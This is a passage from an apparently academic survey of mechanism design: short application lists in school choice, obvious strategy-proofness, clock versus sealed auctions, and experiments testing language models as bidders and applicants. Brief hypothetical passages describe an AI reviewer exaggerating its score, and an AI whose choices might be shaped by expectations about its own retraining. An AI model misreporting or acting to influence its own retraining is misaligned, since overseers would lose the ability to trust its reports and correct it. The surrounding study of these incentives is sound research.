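| First | Park | Lake | Lake | Cara | Cara | Ana |
| Second | Lake | Park | Hill | Ana | Ana | Ben |
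| Third | Hill | Hill | Park | Ben | Ben | Cara |

Under deferred acceptance with full, honest lists, Ana applies to Park while Ben and Cara apply to Lake. Lake keeps Ben and rejects Cara, who then gets into Hill. Cara loses nothing by trying Lake first, because her priority at Hill is the same whenever she applies. For students who can list every school, deferred acceptance is strategy-proof.

The Boston mechanism gives the same result here, but honesty is riskier for Cara. If Ana put Hill first, she would take its only seat in the first round, and Cara would end up at Park, her last choice. Under deferred acceptance, Cara would displace Ana.

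Suppose each student may name only one school. There is then only one round, and the two mechanisms are identical. If Cara names Lake and either of the others does too, she gets no place. If she names Hill, she is certain to get in. Say Lake is worth 10 to her, Hill 6 and no place 0. She should name Lake only if she thinks there is at least a 60% chance that neither Ana nor Ben will. The short list replaces an easy honest report with one that depends on predicting what the others will do, much as a one-name ballot does.

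Yet this short list satisfies outcome closure. Pápai (2026) shows in *Singleton-Attainability and Transparent Access in Matching* that under deferred acceptance, a student who could get a school with some list could also get it by listing that school alone. One-school lists therefore add no bad equilibria, and in this example they remove one. With longer lists, Ana may list Park and Lake, Ben Park and Hill, and Cara Lake and Park. Cara then gets Lake and Ben gets Hill, his last choice, although Lake ranks him above Cara. Ben can't gain by applying to Lake, because he would displace Cara, who would displace Ana at Park, who would then displace Ben at Lake. With one-school lists, the only equilibrium outcome is the one that full, honest lists produce.

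So the same limit helps students who know what the others will do and hurts students who don't. A designer who wants agents to report without studying one another should care more about the second effect, but checking for outcome closure does not reveal it.

Haeringer and Klijn prove more generally that under deferred acceptance, any equilibrium with a short limit on list length remains an equilibrium when the limit is raised. They also show that a limit below the total number of schools typically leaves students without a dominant strategy. Students should still rank the schools they list in their true order, but choosing which schools to leave out is difficult. Many applicants face this choice. New York City let students list 12 of about 500 high-school programs, and roughly a quarter of them used every slot. The shorter lists were not necessarily honest, because *Allocating Students to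 Schools* (2025) explains that applicants may leave out programs they think will reject them.

Short lists cause even worse problems under some other rules. Economists have proposed a more efficient variant of deferred acceptance, and Flanders has introduced a restricted version of it for secondary schools. Under the variant, a student may need to list an extra school below the one they want, because applying to the extra school sets off a chain of rejections that frees a seat at the preferred one. A limit on list length can therefore put a school out of reach even for a student who lists it. Pápai proves that outcomes can depend on extra entries in this way under every rule that makes some students better off than deferred acceptance and none worse off.

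In 2013 the economists Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez proposed a way to compare rules that are all open to manipulation. Rule A is more manipulable than rule B if someone can gain by misreporting under A in every situation where someone can under B, and also in some situations where no one can under B. By this measure, deferred acceptance gets more manipulable as the permitted list gets shorter. The Boston mechanism is also more manipulable than deferred acceptance with the same limit on list length, if that limit is two or more.

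If Ana, Ben and Cara can each list two schools and all list their true top two, they get the same places as with full lists, and nobody can gain by misreporting. But Ben still has to guess what the others will list. If Ana put Lake first and Cara put Park first, his true top two would leave him without a place while Hill stood empty. Pathak and Sönmez's comparison also leaves out how likely such situations are and how much someone would gain by misreporting.

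### What people do with a three-school list

Calsamiglia, Haeringer and Klijn (2009), in an experiment also titled *Constrained School Choice*, tested the effect on 864 university students in Barcelona. Each session had 36 participants and seven schools with 36 seats in total. Participants knew their own payoffs, which went up to €16, and each had a guaranteed seat at a home school if they applied there in time. Some could rank all seven schools and others only three. Participants tended to want the same schools in one set of sessions and had unrelated preferences in the other. The researchers counted a list as truthful if it followed the participant's true preferences down to the home school, or for the first three entries if the home school came later.

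| Mechanism and preferences | Truthful with full lists | Truthful with three-school lists |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance, similar preferences | 58.3% | 25.0% |
| Deferred acceptance, unrelated preferences | 56.9% | 18.1% |
| Boston, similar preferences | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| Boston, unrelated preferences | 22.2% | 8.3% |

The three-school limit removed most of the advantage that deferred acceptance had over the Boston mechanism. Safe choices account for much of the change. Among participants under deferred acceptance who had similar preferences and whose home school was their fourth choice or lower, 5 of 42 listed it in their top three when they could submit full lists, and 38 of 42 did when they could list only three schools. Average payoffs under deferred acceptance fell by about 5% to 7%.

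Some people also misreported when they had no need to. An honest short list was still optimal for participants whose home school was among their top three, yet in the same sessions the number of them who reported truthfully fell from 23 of 30 to 17 of 30. The sample is small, and the researchers ran the three-school sessions in 2006 and the full-list sessions in 2008, so differences between the groups could explain some of the gap, though they could hardly explain a change from 5 to 38.

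In one result that favored the short list, the share of participants who kept schools in their true order rose from 73.6% to 95.8% under deferred acceptance with similar preferences. Calsamiglia and colleagues suggest that the risk of ending up with no school made people think harder. A three-school list also offers fewer chances to put schools in the wrong order, which may explain part of the increase.

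### Shorter is not always easier

Another argument for short forms is that agents make fewer mistakes on them. *Complexity Beyond Incentives* (Hakimov and Khanna, 2026) tested this with 810 students. In the experiment, 27 participants competed for 27 university places, each defined by a university, a field of study and a tuition level. In most versions, places were assigned in order of exam score, with each participant getting their highest-ranked place still available. Honesty is a dominant strategy under this rule if participants can rank all the places.

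One group ranked all 27 places. A second group ranked the three universities, the three fields and the three tuition levels separately, and the software combined these into a full ranking in which the university always mattered most and tuition least. A third group did the same but also gave each attribute a weight. There are about 10<sup>28</sup> ways to rank 27 places, but only 216 ways to fill in three rankings of three.

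The shorter forms made reports less accurate overall. This is unsurprising when a participant's preferences don't fit the form. Someone who would give up the best university to avoid high tuition can't say so on a form that always puts the university first, and may get a better place by ranking a cheaper university above ones they like more. But even when the university did matter most, the form without weights was only about as accurate as the full ranking, and the form with weights was less accurate.

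Long rankings also led to mistakes. Some participants had no strategic decision to make and earned money simply for ranking the 27 places correctly, but they still made many errors, especially when their preferences were complex. The most accurate participants picked one place from those still available when their turn came. They reported much less than a full ranking but could still choose any place they were able to get. A language model may find long rankings easier than a student does, but a form that can't express its preferences would give it the same incentive to misreport.

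### A test for merged messages

Whether a short form is safe depends on which types it merges. For every two true types that would send the same message, the designer should check whether either would gain by sending a different message under some behavior of the other agents. One such case shows that the intended reports are unsafe.

| Short form | Two merged types | Can either gain from another message? |
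|---|---|---|
| Yes or no to a fixed price of $50 | Values of $60 and $90, both "yes" | No |
| Bids in steps of $25, bidder wins ties | Values of $60 and $70, both "$50" | No |
| Bids in steps of $25, coin toss for ties | Values of $60 and $70, both "$50" | Yes, if the rival bids $50: a bid of $75 wins for certain |
| One-school list, for Cara | Lake then Hill, and Lake then Park, both "Lake" | Yes, if Ben names Lake: Hill is better for the first type and Park for the second |

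If the longer form was strategy-proof and the shorter one keeps its rule, the designer needs to check only the types whose honest message was removed. For every other type, the honest message was already the best choice whatever the other agents reported, and removing messages doesn't change that. If the rule has changed too, the designer needs to check every type, including those that share a message with no other type.

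A failed check also suggests a repair. In the auction, a fixed tie rule is enough. In the school example, the district could promise Cara a seat at Hill if Lake rejects her. She could then safely name Lake if Hill were her second choice, but if she preferred Park to Hill, she would still have to guess unless the form had a second line.

The test is reliable only if the designer's list of types includes those the agents may actually have. Cara's case is manageable because she cares only about which school she attends. If agents could rank three or more possible outcomes in any order, Gibbard's theorem implies that no form can pass the test unless one agent can dictate the result.

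## Single choices and obvious strategy-proofness

Even when a form passes the test for merged messages, an agent may still answer dishonestly if it doesn't see why honesty is best. Hakimov and Khanna's participants made fewer mistakes when they picked one university place at their turn than when they ranked all 27 in advance, although ranking them honestly was a dominant strategy. An honest participant gets the same place either way, so strategy-proofness can't explain the difference. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) proposed a stricter standard that can explain it.

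### Worst case against best case

An *earliest point of departure* between two strategies is a point in the game that the agent could reach by following either one, and at which they call for different actions. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if, compared with any other strategy, its worst possible outcome from each earliest point of departure is at least as good as the other strategy's best possible outcome from that point. A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* (OSP) if each agent has an obviously dominant strategy whatever its preferences.

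Let *z* stand for everything outside the agent's control, meaning chance and the other agents' moves. Ordinary dominance requires honesty to do at least as well as a deviation under each *z*. Obvious dominance requires the worst outcome from honesty to be at least as good as the best outcome from the deviation, across every *z* consistent with reaching the point where the two first differ.

In a sealed second-price auction, a bidder who values an item at $10 moves only once, so bids of $10 and $11 diverge at that move. The worst result of bidding $10 is losing and earning nothing, while the best result of bidding $11 is getting the item for free because nobody else bids, for a profit of $10. The auction is therefore not obviously strategy-proof, even though a bid of $10 would also have won the free item.

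In an ascending clock auction, the price rises steadily and each bidder decides whether to stay or leave for good. The last one left gets the item at the price where the last rival left. Suppose the item is worth $10 to a bidder and the price has reached $6. Leaving now gives the bidder zero, and staying with a plan to leave at $10 gives it zero at worst. Above $10, leaving gives zero, while staying can only lead to zero or a loss. At every price, the worst outcome of bidding honestly is therefore at least as good as the best outcome of deviating, as obvious strategy-proofness requires.

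The two auctions have the same winner and payment when bidders are honest, so OSP depends on how an agent gets to act. A designer can lose it by asking for more information at once. If the auctioneer collects each bidder's maximum in advance and runs the clock on the bidders' behalf, the auction becomes a sealed one and is no longer OSP. The revelation principle, which lets a designer replace any mechanism with a request for full reports, does not hold for OSP.

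Under an OSP mechanism, it is also true that no group can misreport together in a way that makes every member strictly better off. When the first member departs from honesty, the best result they could get is no better than the worst they could get by staying honest.

### An agent that can't reason case by case

Li gives two reasons to care about this standard, each supported by a theorem. The first concerns an agent that knows which outcomes could follow each of its moves but can't work out which outcomes of different moves occur in the same case. Suppose it ranks four outcomes, from best to worst, A, B, C, D. Moving left leads to A or C, and moving right leads to B or D, depending on a second agent's choice. If one choice gives A for left and B for right, and the other gives C for left and D for right, moving left is dominant. If the pairs are instead A with D and C with B, moving right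 is sometimes better. An agent that knows only the possible outcomes of each move can't tell these two games apart.

Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when it is dominant in every game that such an agent could confuse with the real one. For example, a second-price auction looks like a third-price auction to this agent, because in both a bidder either gets the item for no more than its bid or gets nothing. But in a third-price auction with rival bids of $12 and $5, a bidder who values the item at $10 should bid $13, which wins the item for $5. An obviously dominant strategy remains dominant even if the agent mistakes the rules in this way.

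Li also tested the idea in the laboratory, with three pairs of mechanisms that should produce identical outcomes. In each pair, people played the dominant strategy more often in the OSP version, even after five rounds with feedback. The older language models in Zhu and colleagues' experiments also did better in clock auctions, though possibly for other reasons.

It is less clear whether obviousness in Li's sense is what helped. Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, points out that a clock also breaks the problem into small comparisons, since at each price the bidder only compares leaving now with leaving one step later. An experiment by Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch separated the two effects. Some of their subjects submitted a sealed bid and then watched a clock carry it out. This auction isn't OSP, but it closed about half of the gap in honest bidding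 between the sealed and clock auctions. Letting people bid as the clock ran, which makes the auction OSP, accounted for another 12% of the gap, but this effect was not statistically significant. Showing bidders when their rivals left accounted for almost 40%.

A game can also fail OSP even when the best choice is easy to see. In one of Zhang's examples, two players each pick a number, and each receives its own number plus a large multiple of the other's. Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 10 and the multiple is 11. Both players should pick 10, but the game fails OSP because picking 10 could yield as little as 10, while picking 9 could yield as much as 119.

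### Promises an agent can check

Li's other theorem concerns trust in the auctioneer. Suppose a bidder submits a sealed bid of $10 and the only rival bids $4. The auctioneer can invent a bid of $9.99 and charge that. The bidder cannot detect this, and a bidder that expects such manipulation should bid less than its value.

In Li's model, the designer talks privately to one agent at a time and then announces an outcome. The designer can make an agent only those promises whose breach the agent could detect from its own messages and the outcome. Each agent's strategy must be optimal whatever the other agents do, and whatever the designer does without breaking its promise to that agent. Li proves that a designer can carry out a rule under these conditions exactly when some obviously strategy-proof (OSP) mechanism can carry it out.

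In a clock auction, it is enough for the auctioneer to promise that the price will only rise, that the bidder may leave at any time without paying, and that a winner pays the current price. The auctioneer could still invent rivals and push the price up to $9.99, which would cost the bidder as much as in the sealed auction. But the bidder's best plan would still be to stay until $10, so the promises keep it honest even though they don't protect it from being overcharged.

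This could matter for AI agents because they often can't check how their reports are used. An AI reviewer that believes the funder averages its score with two harsh human scores has reason to exaggerate, and the funder may be unable to convince it otherwise. If the funder instead offers three projects and promises to fund whichever one the AI picks, the AI doesn't need to know whether other reviewers exist. But it does need to believe the promise and be able to see which project gets funded, and seeing this would let it detect a breach but not necessarily prevent one.

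Such promises also don't cover what happens after the game ends. Li assumes that the mechanism describes the whole interaction, and notes that agents often lose their dominant strategies if they can reward or harm one another later. The same problem arises for an AI that expects its choice to affect its own retraining, and the AI may be unable to check a promise about that retraining.

### How far ahead the agent must plan

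The right strategy in the clock auction is obvious only to a bidder that can count on itself to leave at $10. In *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design*, Pycia and Troyan (2023) vary this assumption. At each move, their agent plans for only some of its own later moves, called its *planning horizon*, and may revise the plan when it reaches them. The planned action passes their test if its worst possible result is at least as good as the best possible result of any other action, whatever happens at moves outside the horizon, including any of the agent's own.

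| Later moves the agent can plan | Standard | Examples that pass |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | OSP | Clock auction; chess for White, if White can force a win |
| Only the next one | One-step simple | Clock auction |
| None | Strongly obviously strategy-proof (SOSP) | Buying at a posted price |

At a price of $6, a bidder that can plan one move ahead can decide to stay now and leave at the next opportunity. The worst result is zero, the same as leaving at once, so staying passes the test. A bidder that can't plan at all has no safe action, because if it stays it might go on staying and win at $15, and leaving gives up a possible win at $6.

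When no money changes hands and agents may rank their outcomes in any order, every OSP mechanism is equivalent to a clinch-or-pass game, which Pycia and Troyan call a *millipede game*. On its turn, an agent can take one of the outcomes on offer and leave, or pass and wait for something better. To make passing safe, the game must let the agent take anything it turned down earlier if an outcome it was hoping for becomes impossible.

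Even so, passing can require a lot of foresight. In one of their games, two agents take turns and there are 100 objects. One agent likes object 100 best and object 1 second best, and it is offered object 1 first. It should pass, but it may have to wait dozens of moves before it can get either object. One-step simplicity rules out such games. After a pass, the agent's next turn must let it choose either any object it could have taken before or any object that was possible but not yet on offer. The designer can then explain the game one step at a time.

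None of these standards measures how hard it is to find the best option. Zhang observes that a Sudoku puzzle with a unique solution is SOSP, because the right answer wins whatever anyone else does. Likewise, a funder could let an AI choose from the 15,504 possible sets of five winners from twenty proposals. The AI wouldn't need to predict anyone else's choices, but it would still have to work out which set it liked best.

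### One choice from a menu

Pycia and Troyan prove that every SOSP mechanism is equivalent to one in which agents move in sequence, each at most once, and choose from a menu that may depend on earlier agents' choices. An agent offered three or more options gets the one it picks, but if there are only two, the result may also depend on what others do. The theorem leaves out options that any agent would like less than another option, such as the same item at a higher price, and otherwise assumes that agents may rank the options in any order.

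A third option matters because an agent can rank it between the other two. Suppose one move could lead to X or Y, depending on what other agents do, and another move leads to Z. An agent that ranks them X, Z, Y can't safely make the first move, because it might lead to Y, or the second, because it might mean missing X. The mechanism is obviously strategy-proof only if some other move guarantees X. By the same argument, an agent that ranks them Y, Z, X needs a move that guarantees Y. Once both guarantees exist, no agent needs the uncertain move.

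When there are only two options, no other option can rank between them. Suppose two agents each have a task. The first can keep its own or offer to swap, and the second then decides whether to accept. If the first agent prefers the other task, offering to swap can't hurt, because it ends up with either that task or the one it already has. The same reasoning applies to a rule that funds a project only if every reviewer approves. Majority voting among three reviewers is strategy-proof but fails even the weaker OSP test, because a reviewer who wants the project funded could vote yes and see it rejected, or vote no and see it funded.

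A single choice also protects the agent from its own later behavior. Suppose the bidder values the item at $10 and the clock price is $5. It thinks it has a 30% chance of winning at $7, but also a 10% chance of getting carried away and paying $30. Staying is then worth 0.3 × 3 − 0.1 × 20, or −$1.10, so it should leave at once. If the seller instead offered the item at a fixed price of $7, the bidder could accept, and neither a later error nor a later change in what it wants could alter the result. For an AI agent, such a change might come from a new prompt or an update between moves. The choice is still only as good as the agent's preferences at the time, and the agent may regret it afterward.

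This simplicity makes it easy for an agent to get what it wants, which may not be what the designer wants. It removes mistakes, including ones that might have helped the designer. In the running model, letting the agent name any action is a single choice from a menu. An agent with a bias of 0.4 will choose *t* + 0.4, giving the designer a loss of 0.16. The agent is equally likely to be unbiased and cause no loss, so the average loss is still 0.08. A hostile agent would find the most harmful option just as easily.

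A designer that knows enough about the outcomes can keep some control. Valenzuela-Stookey (2026), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Multi-Dimensional Allocation and the Value of Choice*, considers a hospital that wants to move cases to the doctors who handle them best. It doesn't know which cases each doctor prefers, and every doctor may insist on keeping the current workload. Suppose the hospital offers each doctor three options:

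- keep the current cases
- take five more heart cases for every four fewer lung cases
- take five more lung cases for every four fewer heart cases

The doctor picks a direction, and the hospital decides how far to go, if at all. No doctor can benefit from both trades, because the first helps only if heart cases are lighter work than lung cases, and the second only if they are heavier. A doctor who picks the welcome trade therefore never ends up worse off than now, while picking the other never leaves them better off, so the menu is obviously strategy-proof (OSP).

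Valenzuela-Stookey shows that when agents choose a set of acceptable workloads and the designer picks from within it, effectively all OSP menus take this form. These menus never need more options than the number of task types plus one. The hospital can always do at least as well as under the current assignment, whatever the doctors want, because it can decline to trade. But this guarantee requires the hospital to know how well each doctor handles each kind of case. In the running model only the agent knows *t*, so the designer can't tell which trades to decline.

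### What a designer gives up

When one item is for sale and payments are allowed, SOSP essentially limits the seller to approaching buyers one by one with a posted price. Pycia and Troyan note that if there are at least two buyers and each could have any of three or more values, no such mechanism can always give the item to the buyer who values it most.

Using posted prices instead of a clock auction can lose little value. Suppose there are two bidders whose values are independent and equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A clock auction gives the item to the bidder who values it more, and that bidder's value averages 2/3. With posted prices, the seller can offer the item to the first bidder for 1/2, the second bidder's average value, and give it to the second for free if the first declines. The first bidder accepts half the time, with an average value of 3/4, and otherwise the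 item goes to the second, whose value averages 1/2. The overall average is therefore 5/8, about 94% of the auction's average, although the bidder who values the item less gets it a quarter of the time.

The two-option exception allows a slightly better rule. The seller asks whether the first bidder will buy at 1/3 if the second bidder turns down a price of 2/3. If the first bidder refuses, the second gets the item for free. The table also includes rules designed to raise revenue, and an unsold item counts as zero.

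| Rule | Average value to whoever gets the item | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Clock auction from 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Price of 1/2, then free | 0.625 | 0.250 |
| Standby offer at 1/3, then 2/3 or free | 0.648 | 0.296 |
| Clock auction from 1/2 | 0.583 | 0.417 |
| Price of 5/8, then 1/2 | 0.539 | 0.391 |

These posted prices do well partly because the seller knows how the values are distributed. The seller can run a clock auction that starts at zero without knowing this, because the bidders' decisions set the price.

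When there is no money and each agent cares only about what it receives, limiting each agent to a single choice need not reduce efficiency. The designer can draw an order at random and let each agent in turn pick from what is left. No other allocation would then make some agents better off without making others worse off. Pycia and Troyan (2016), in *Obvious Dominance and Random Priority*, found that this is effectively the only OSP mechanism that is both efficient in this sense and symmetric among the agents.

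Obvious strategy-proofness is much harder to achieve when the designer also wants to respect priorities, as in school admissions. A placement is *stable* if no student and school would both rather have each other than what they got. Deferred acceptance, which is strategy-proof with full lists, produces stable placements. But Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2015), in *Stable matching mechanisms are not obviously strategy-proof*, prove that in general no way of questioning the students makes a stable rule OSP.

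Their proof needs only three students and three schools with one seat each. Suppose the schools have these priorities, and each student has one of two possible rankings:

| School | Priority | Student | First possible ranking | Second possible ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | Ana, Ben, Cara | Ana | Lake, Hill, Park | Hill, Park, Lake |
| Hill | Ben, Cara, Ana | Ben | Park, Lake, Hill | Lake, Hill, Park |
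| Lake | Cara, Ana, Ben | Cara | Hill, Park, Lake | Park, Lake, Hill |

One student must be the first to reveal which ranking they have. The students' positions are symmetrical, so suppose it is Ana and she has her second ranking. If she reports it truthfully, she may end up at Park, because Cara may apply to Hill and has priority there. If she claims the first ranking, she may end up at Hill, because Ben may take Park and push Cara to Lake, where Cara displaces Ana. Ana prefers Hill to Park, so the best result of lying is better for her than the worst result of honesty. Deferred acceptance is the only stable rule that is strategy-proof for students, so no other stable rule can be obviously strategy-proof either.

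There are exceptions. If every school has the same priorities, students can pick in that order. More generally, an OSP version exists if no school ranks student A above B and B above C while another school ranks C above A. In large markets with random priorities, however, a stable procedure will almost certainly not be OSP for more than two students. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski conclude that better explanations may not prevent mistakes in such systems, which makes it more important that participants trust the advice to report their true preferences.

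Selling several items causes a similar problem, even if the items are unrelated. Suppose a bidder values each of two items at $10, and the seller runs one clock auction after the other. At $6 in the first auction, the bidder should stay. But the worst result of staying is losing both items, and the best result of leaving is getting the second one for free. The two auctions together are therefore not OSP, even though each one is OSP on its own.

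Ron (2023), in *Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, shows how much obvious strategy-proofness (OSP) limits the total value an auction can guarantee when bidders never pay more than they gain and never receive money. Even if a bidder's value for a set of items is just the sum of its values for each, no OSP mechanism without randomness can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best possible total value, where *k* is the number of items or the number of bidders, whichever is smaller. A clock auction that sells everything as one bundle achieves this guarantee. With ten bidders who each want a different one of ten items, the bundle could secure only a tenth of the possible value. Separate sealed second-price auctions would secure all of it if the bidders were honest, which would be a dominant strategy.

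Randomness recovers much of the loss. In *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Ron and Schoepflin (2025) assign each bidder to one of two groups by coin toss. Bidders in the first group report their values but can't win anything. The highest value they report for an item becomes its price, and the bidders in the second group take turns buying whatever they want. An item goes to the bidder who values it most whenever that bidder is in the second group and the runner-up is in the first. This happens at least a quarter of the time, so the mechanism achieves at least a quarter of the best possible value on average, however many items and bidders there are.

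If each bidder wants only one item, a related mechanism guarantees about 37%. For identical items that bidders want in fixed quantities, the proven guarantee is only 0.25%. Ron and Schoepflin also show that no randomized OSP mechanism can guarantee more than 87.5% in the first two settings.

These mechanisms rely on honest reports from bidders who have nothing at stake. A bidder in the first group gets nothing whatever it reports, and that is the only reason honesty passes the test. If it wanted to hurt its rivals, it could price them all out by reporting an enormous value for every item.

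## Whether arguments from limited reasoning apply to AI agents

Obvious strategy-proofness (OSP) is expensive. In general it rules out stable school placements, and without randomness it can guarantee only a tenth of the possible value when ten bidders compete for ten items. The main argument for paying this price comes from research on people:

1. Agents misplay strategy-proof rules because comparing their options case by case is hard.
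2. Simpler moves, such as staying in a clock auction or leaving it, make that comparison unnecessary.
3. Agents therefore play simpler games the way theory predicts.

A designer also has to assume that predictable play leads to good outcomes. Any of these assumptions could fail for an AI agent. The agent might make mistakes for reasons other than limited reasoning, reason well enough to need no help, or play perfectly but pursue the wrong goal.

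### Clock auctions with four models

Zhu and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. They chose these older models, which could follow the task but still made enough errors to study. Each auction had three bidders, with values between $0 and $49. In the clock version, the price rose in steps of 50 cents, and bidders didn't learn when rivals left. The table shows how far the average bid was from the bidder's value.

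| Model | Sealed bid | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

All four models improved, though Gemini only slightly. The typical size of the errors also fell, so the improvement in the averages was not just high and low bids cancelling out. Sealed bids missed the bidder's value by about $3.20 on average, while losing bidders in the clock auctions dropped out within $0.33 to $1.16 of it. A clock auction ends before the winner reaches its limit, so the results don't show whether the winner would have paid too much.

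The models also wrote a short plan before each move. In the clock auctions, Claude's average error was $0.27 when its plan stated the rule of staying until the price reaches the bidder's value, and $0.43 when it didn't. The format seems to be the main reason the errors were small, whether or not the model could explain the strategy, as expected from the second step of the argument.

### Why the models bid too low

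The first step has less support. The most common plan in the sealed auctions was to bid a little below value to keep a profit margin. That makes sense when winners pay their own bids, but not when they pay the second-highest bid. GPT-4o planned to bid below its value in 66% of first-price auctions, 68% of second-price auctions and 60% of third-price auctions, where theory recommends bidding above it. Its average bid was between 82% and 88% of its value under all three rules. GPT-4o seems to have applied the same habit under each rule, because a model that tried and failed to work through the cases would probably have reacted more to the payment rule.

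Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, compared five models with human results reconstructed from published experiments. In second-price auctions, people mostly erred by bidding too high (about 92% of their untruthful bids), while GPT-4o mostly erred by bidding too low (81% of its inaccurate bids). But GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash made larger errors in the same kinds of auction as people did. People's average error was 25% of the theoretical bid in first-price auctions and 6% in second-price auctions, and GPT-4o's errors were 28% and 9%. Clock auction formats reduced errors for people and for every model with enough data. A designer can therefore use these models to guess which of two formats people will find harder, but the similarity doesn't show that people and models make errors for the same reason. The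 much smaller Llama-3-8B had the opposite pattern, with errors of 38% in first-price auctions and 55% in second-price auctions.

Limited reasoning doesn't fully explain why even people misreport their preferences. In *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026) found that participants with higher cognitive ability misreported more often. Two of the three admission rules tested were open to manipulation, so some of this misreporting may have been sensible. But participants were not significantly more truthful under deferred acceptance, the only rule that made honesty a dominant strategy.

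Zhu and colleagues also kept the sealed auction and changed only the instructions. Explaining how the auction works helped the models more than asking them to think harder. When the prompt explained what happens if a bid wins or loses, and that the bid doesn't set the price, the average shortfall fell from $2.67 to $1.13. Asking the models to consider the worst case for each bid had almost no effect on their errors, although the share of plans that mentioned worst cases rose from 2% to 43%. This is unsurprising, because the worst result is zero for any bid up to the bidder's value. Asking the models to consider what the other bidders might do increased the average error by $0.76.

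### Errors that a short format hides

In the school experiment, Zhu and colleagues used four students and four schools, with priorities that allow an OSP version of deferred acceptance. The prompt gave each model its true preference order, so a model could report honestly by copying it. When the models submitted full rankings, they put an average of 4.2% of school pairs in the wrong order. The figures were 7.6% for Gemini, 5.8% for Claude, 2.6% for Gemma and 1.0% for GPT-4o.

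The OSP version asked one student at a time whether a particular school was their favorite among those left. A student who said yes got that school immediately. In this version, the recorded ranking error fell to zero for all four models.

This zero doesn't show that the models answered honestly, because the measure counts pairs of schools ranked in the wrong order, and a student who gets a school after one answer hasn't ranked any pairs. If a student prefers Park but names Hill as their favorite, they go to Hill and no error is recorded. When the researchers checked individual decisions instead, they found 16 errors in Claude's 194 decisions (8.2%), 3 in Gemma's 210, and none in GPT-4o's or Gemini's. In 13 of its errors, Claude turned down the school it was supposed to like best. An error rate per decision isn't comparable with an error rate per pair, so the experiment doesn't establish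 whether the shorter questions made the models more honest. Narrowing any message space creates the same difficulty, because agents that report less also leave less evidence of misreporting.

Poor measurement can also make an honest agent look dishonest. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), Llama 4 Scout bid its exact value in all 30 runs of a strategy-proof auction, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in one. An earlier analysis had rated Llama 4 Scout as less truthful because the software took the first number in each response as the bid, and that number was often part of the model's reasoning.

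Changing the instructions had a clearer effect on school rankings. Zhu and colleagues added a short note that began "Rejections only redirect, never eliminate" and explained that a ranking affects only the order in which schools consider the student. Errors in full rankings fell from 4.2% to 0.2%. These figures are comparable because the message space and the admission rule stayed the same. Prompts that asked for more strategic thinking raised the error rate. It rose to 7.8% when the prompt asked for planning one rejection ahead, and to 9.1% when it asked for thinking about what others expected.

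For models at this level, a designer should try adding a sentence of explanation before removing messages, because it takes almost no effort and keeps the full ranking. But an explanation doesn't always work as well as a new format. In the sealed auction, a similar note reduced the average shortfall only from $2.67 to $1.53, whereas the clock reduced it to about $0.50.

### Stronger models

Zhu and colleagues also ran the sealed auction with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The average error was three cents, so a simpler format could have reduced it very little. More than half of GPT-5's plans included a formal argument that honest bidding is a dominant strategy. Newer models are probably at least as good at a task this simple.

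A clock can even hinder an AI agent. In the experiments by Shah and colleagues, GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly in line with theory in sealed auctions with private values. In the clock auctions, its responses included the dominant strategy, but it never completed the series of stay-or-leave decisions, so the researchers got no usable bids.

Strong reasoning doesn't protect a model that misreads the rules. Zhu and colleagues reworded the second-price auction to say that the highest rival bid sets each bidder's "price to win". This wording is accurate and follows a style that economists developed to make it easier to see that honest bidding is safe. But under it, Claude Sonnet 5 went from bidding its exact value to missing it by $8.70 on average. In 145 plans, most of them written under this wording, it mistook the auction for a first-price one and correctly derived the best strategy for that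 format, which with three bidders is to bid two-thirds of one's value. The same change raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error from $0.12 to $2.24 but didn't affect GPT-5 or GPT-5 mini. Wording also mattered in clock auctions, where Sonnet 5's average error was $0.49 with one description of how values were drawn and $2.12 with another.

Stronger models still make mistakes when there is no dominant strategy. In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder sees only a noisy estimate of its value. The bidder with the most optimistic estimate tends to win, so bidders should lower their bids to allow for this. GPT-5-mini missed the theoretical benchmark by 30% in the first-price version and 15% in the second-price version. This suggests strategy-proofness remains useful for capable models even where obviousness adds little.

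### A single choice can still go wrong

Smaller reasoning models can fail even when they don't have to predict anyone else's behavior. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2026) gave six models with 4 to 14 billion parameters a value and a menu of five or seven bids, each with its estimated chance of winning. The models had to pick the bid with the highest expected profit, which is the chance of winning times the difference between the value and the bid.

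When the researchers cut off the models' reasoning after 768 tokens (word fragments), wrong answers cost 7% to 17% of the profit that exact calculation would have earned on the eBay data. Most of the loss came after a model had already written down the value of the best option, and arithmetic was rarely the problem. The models sometimes ranked that option first and then chose another. When they chose wrongly, they favored the highest bid on the menu, wherever it appeared in the list.

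Much of the loss came from stopping the models early. With up to 4,096 tokens, five of them closed 91% to 100% of the gap between answering without any reasoning and using the calculator. An agent offered a single choice doesn't need to plan or predict others, but it still needs enough time to compare the options.

### Honest rankings without obviousness

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning switched off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five agents on one side of a market had to match with five on the other. The researchers used five sets of preferences, described the market as hiring, high-school admission or nursery admission, and ran each combination 100 times. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which makes manipulation as easy as possible.

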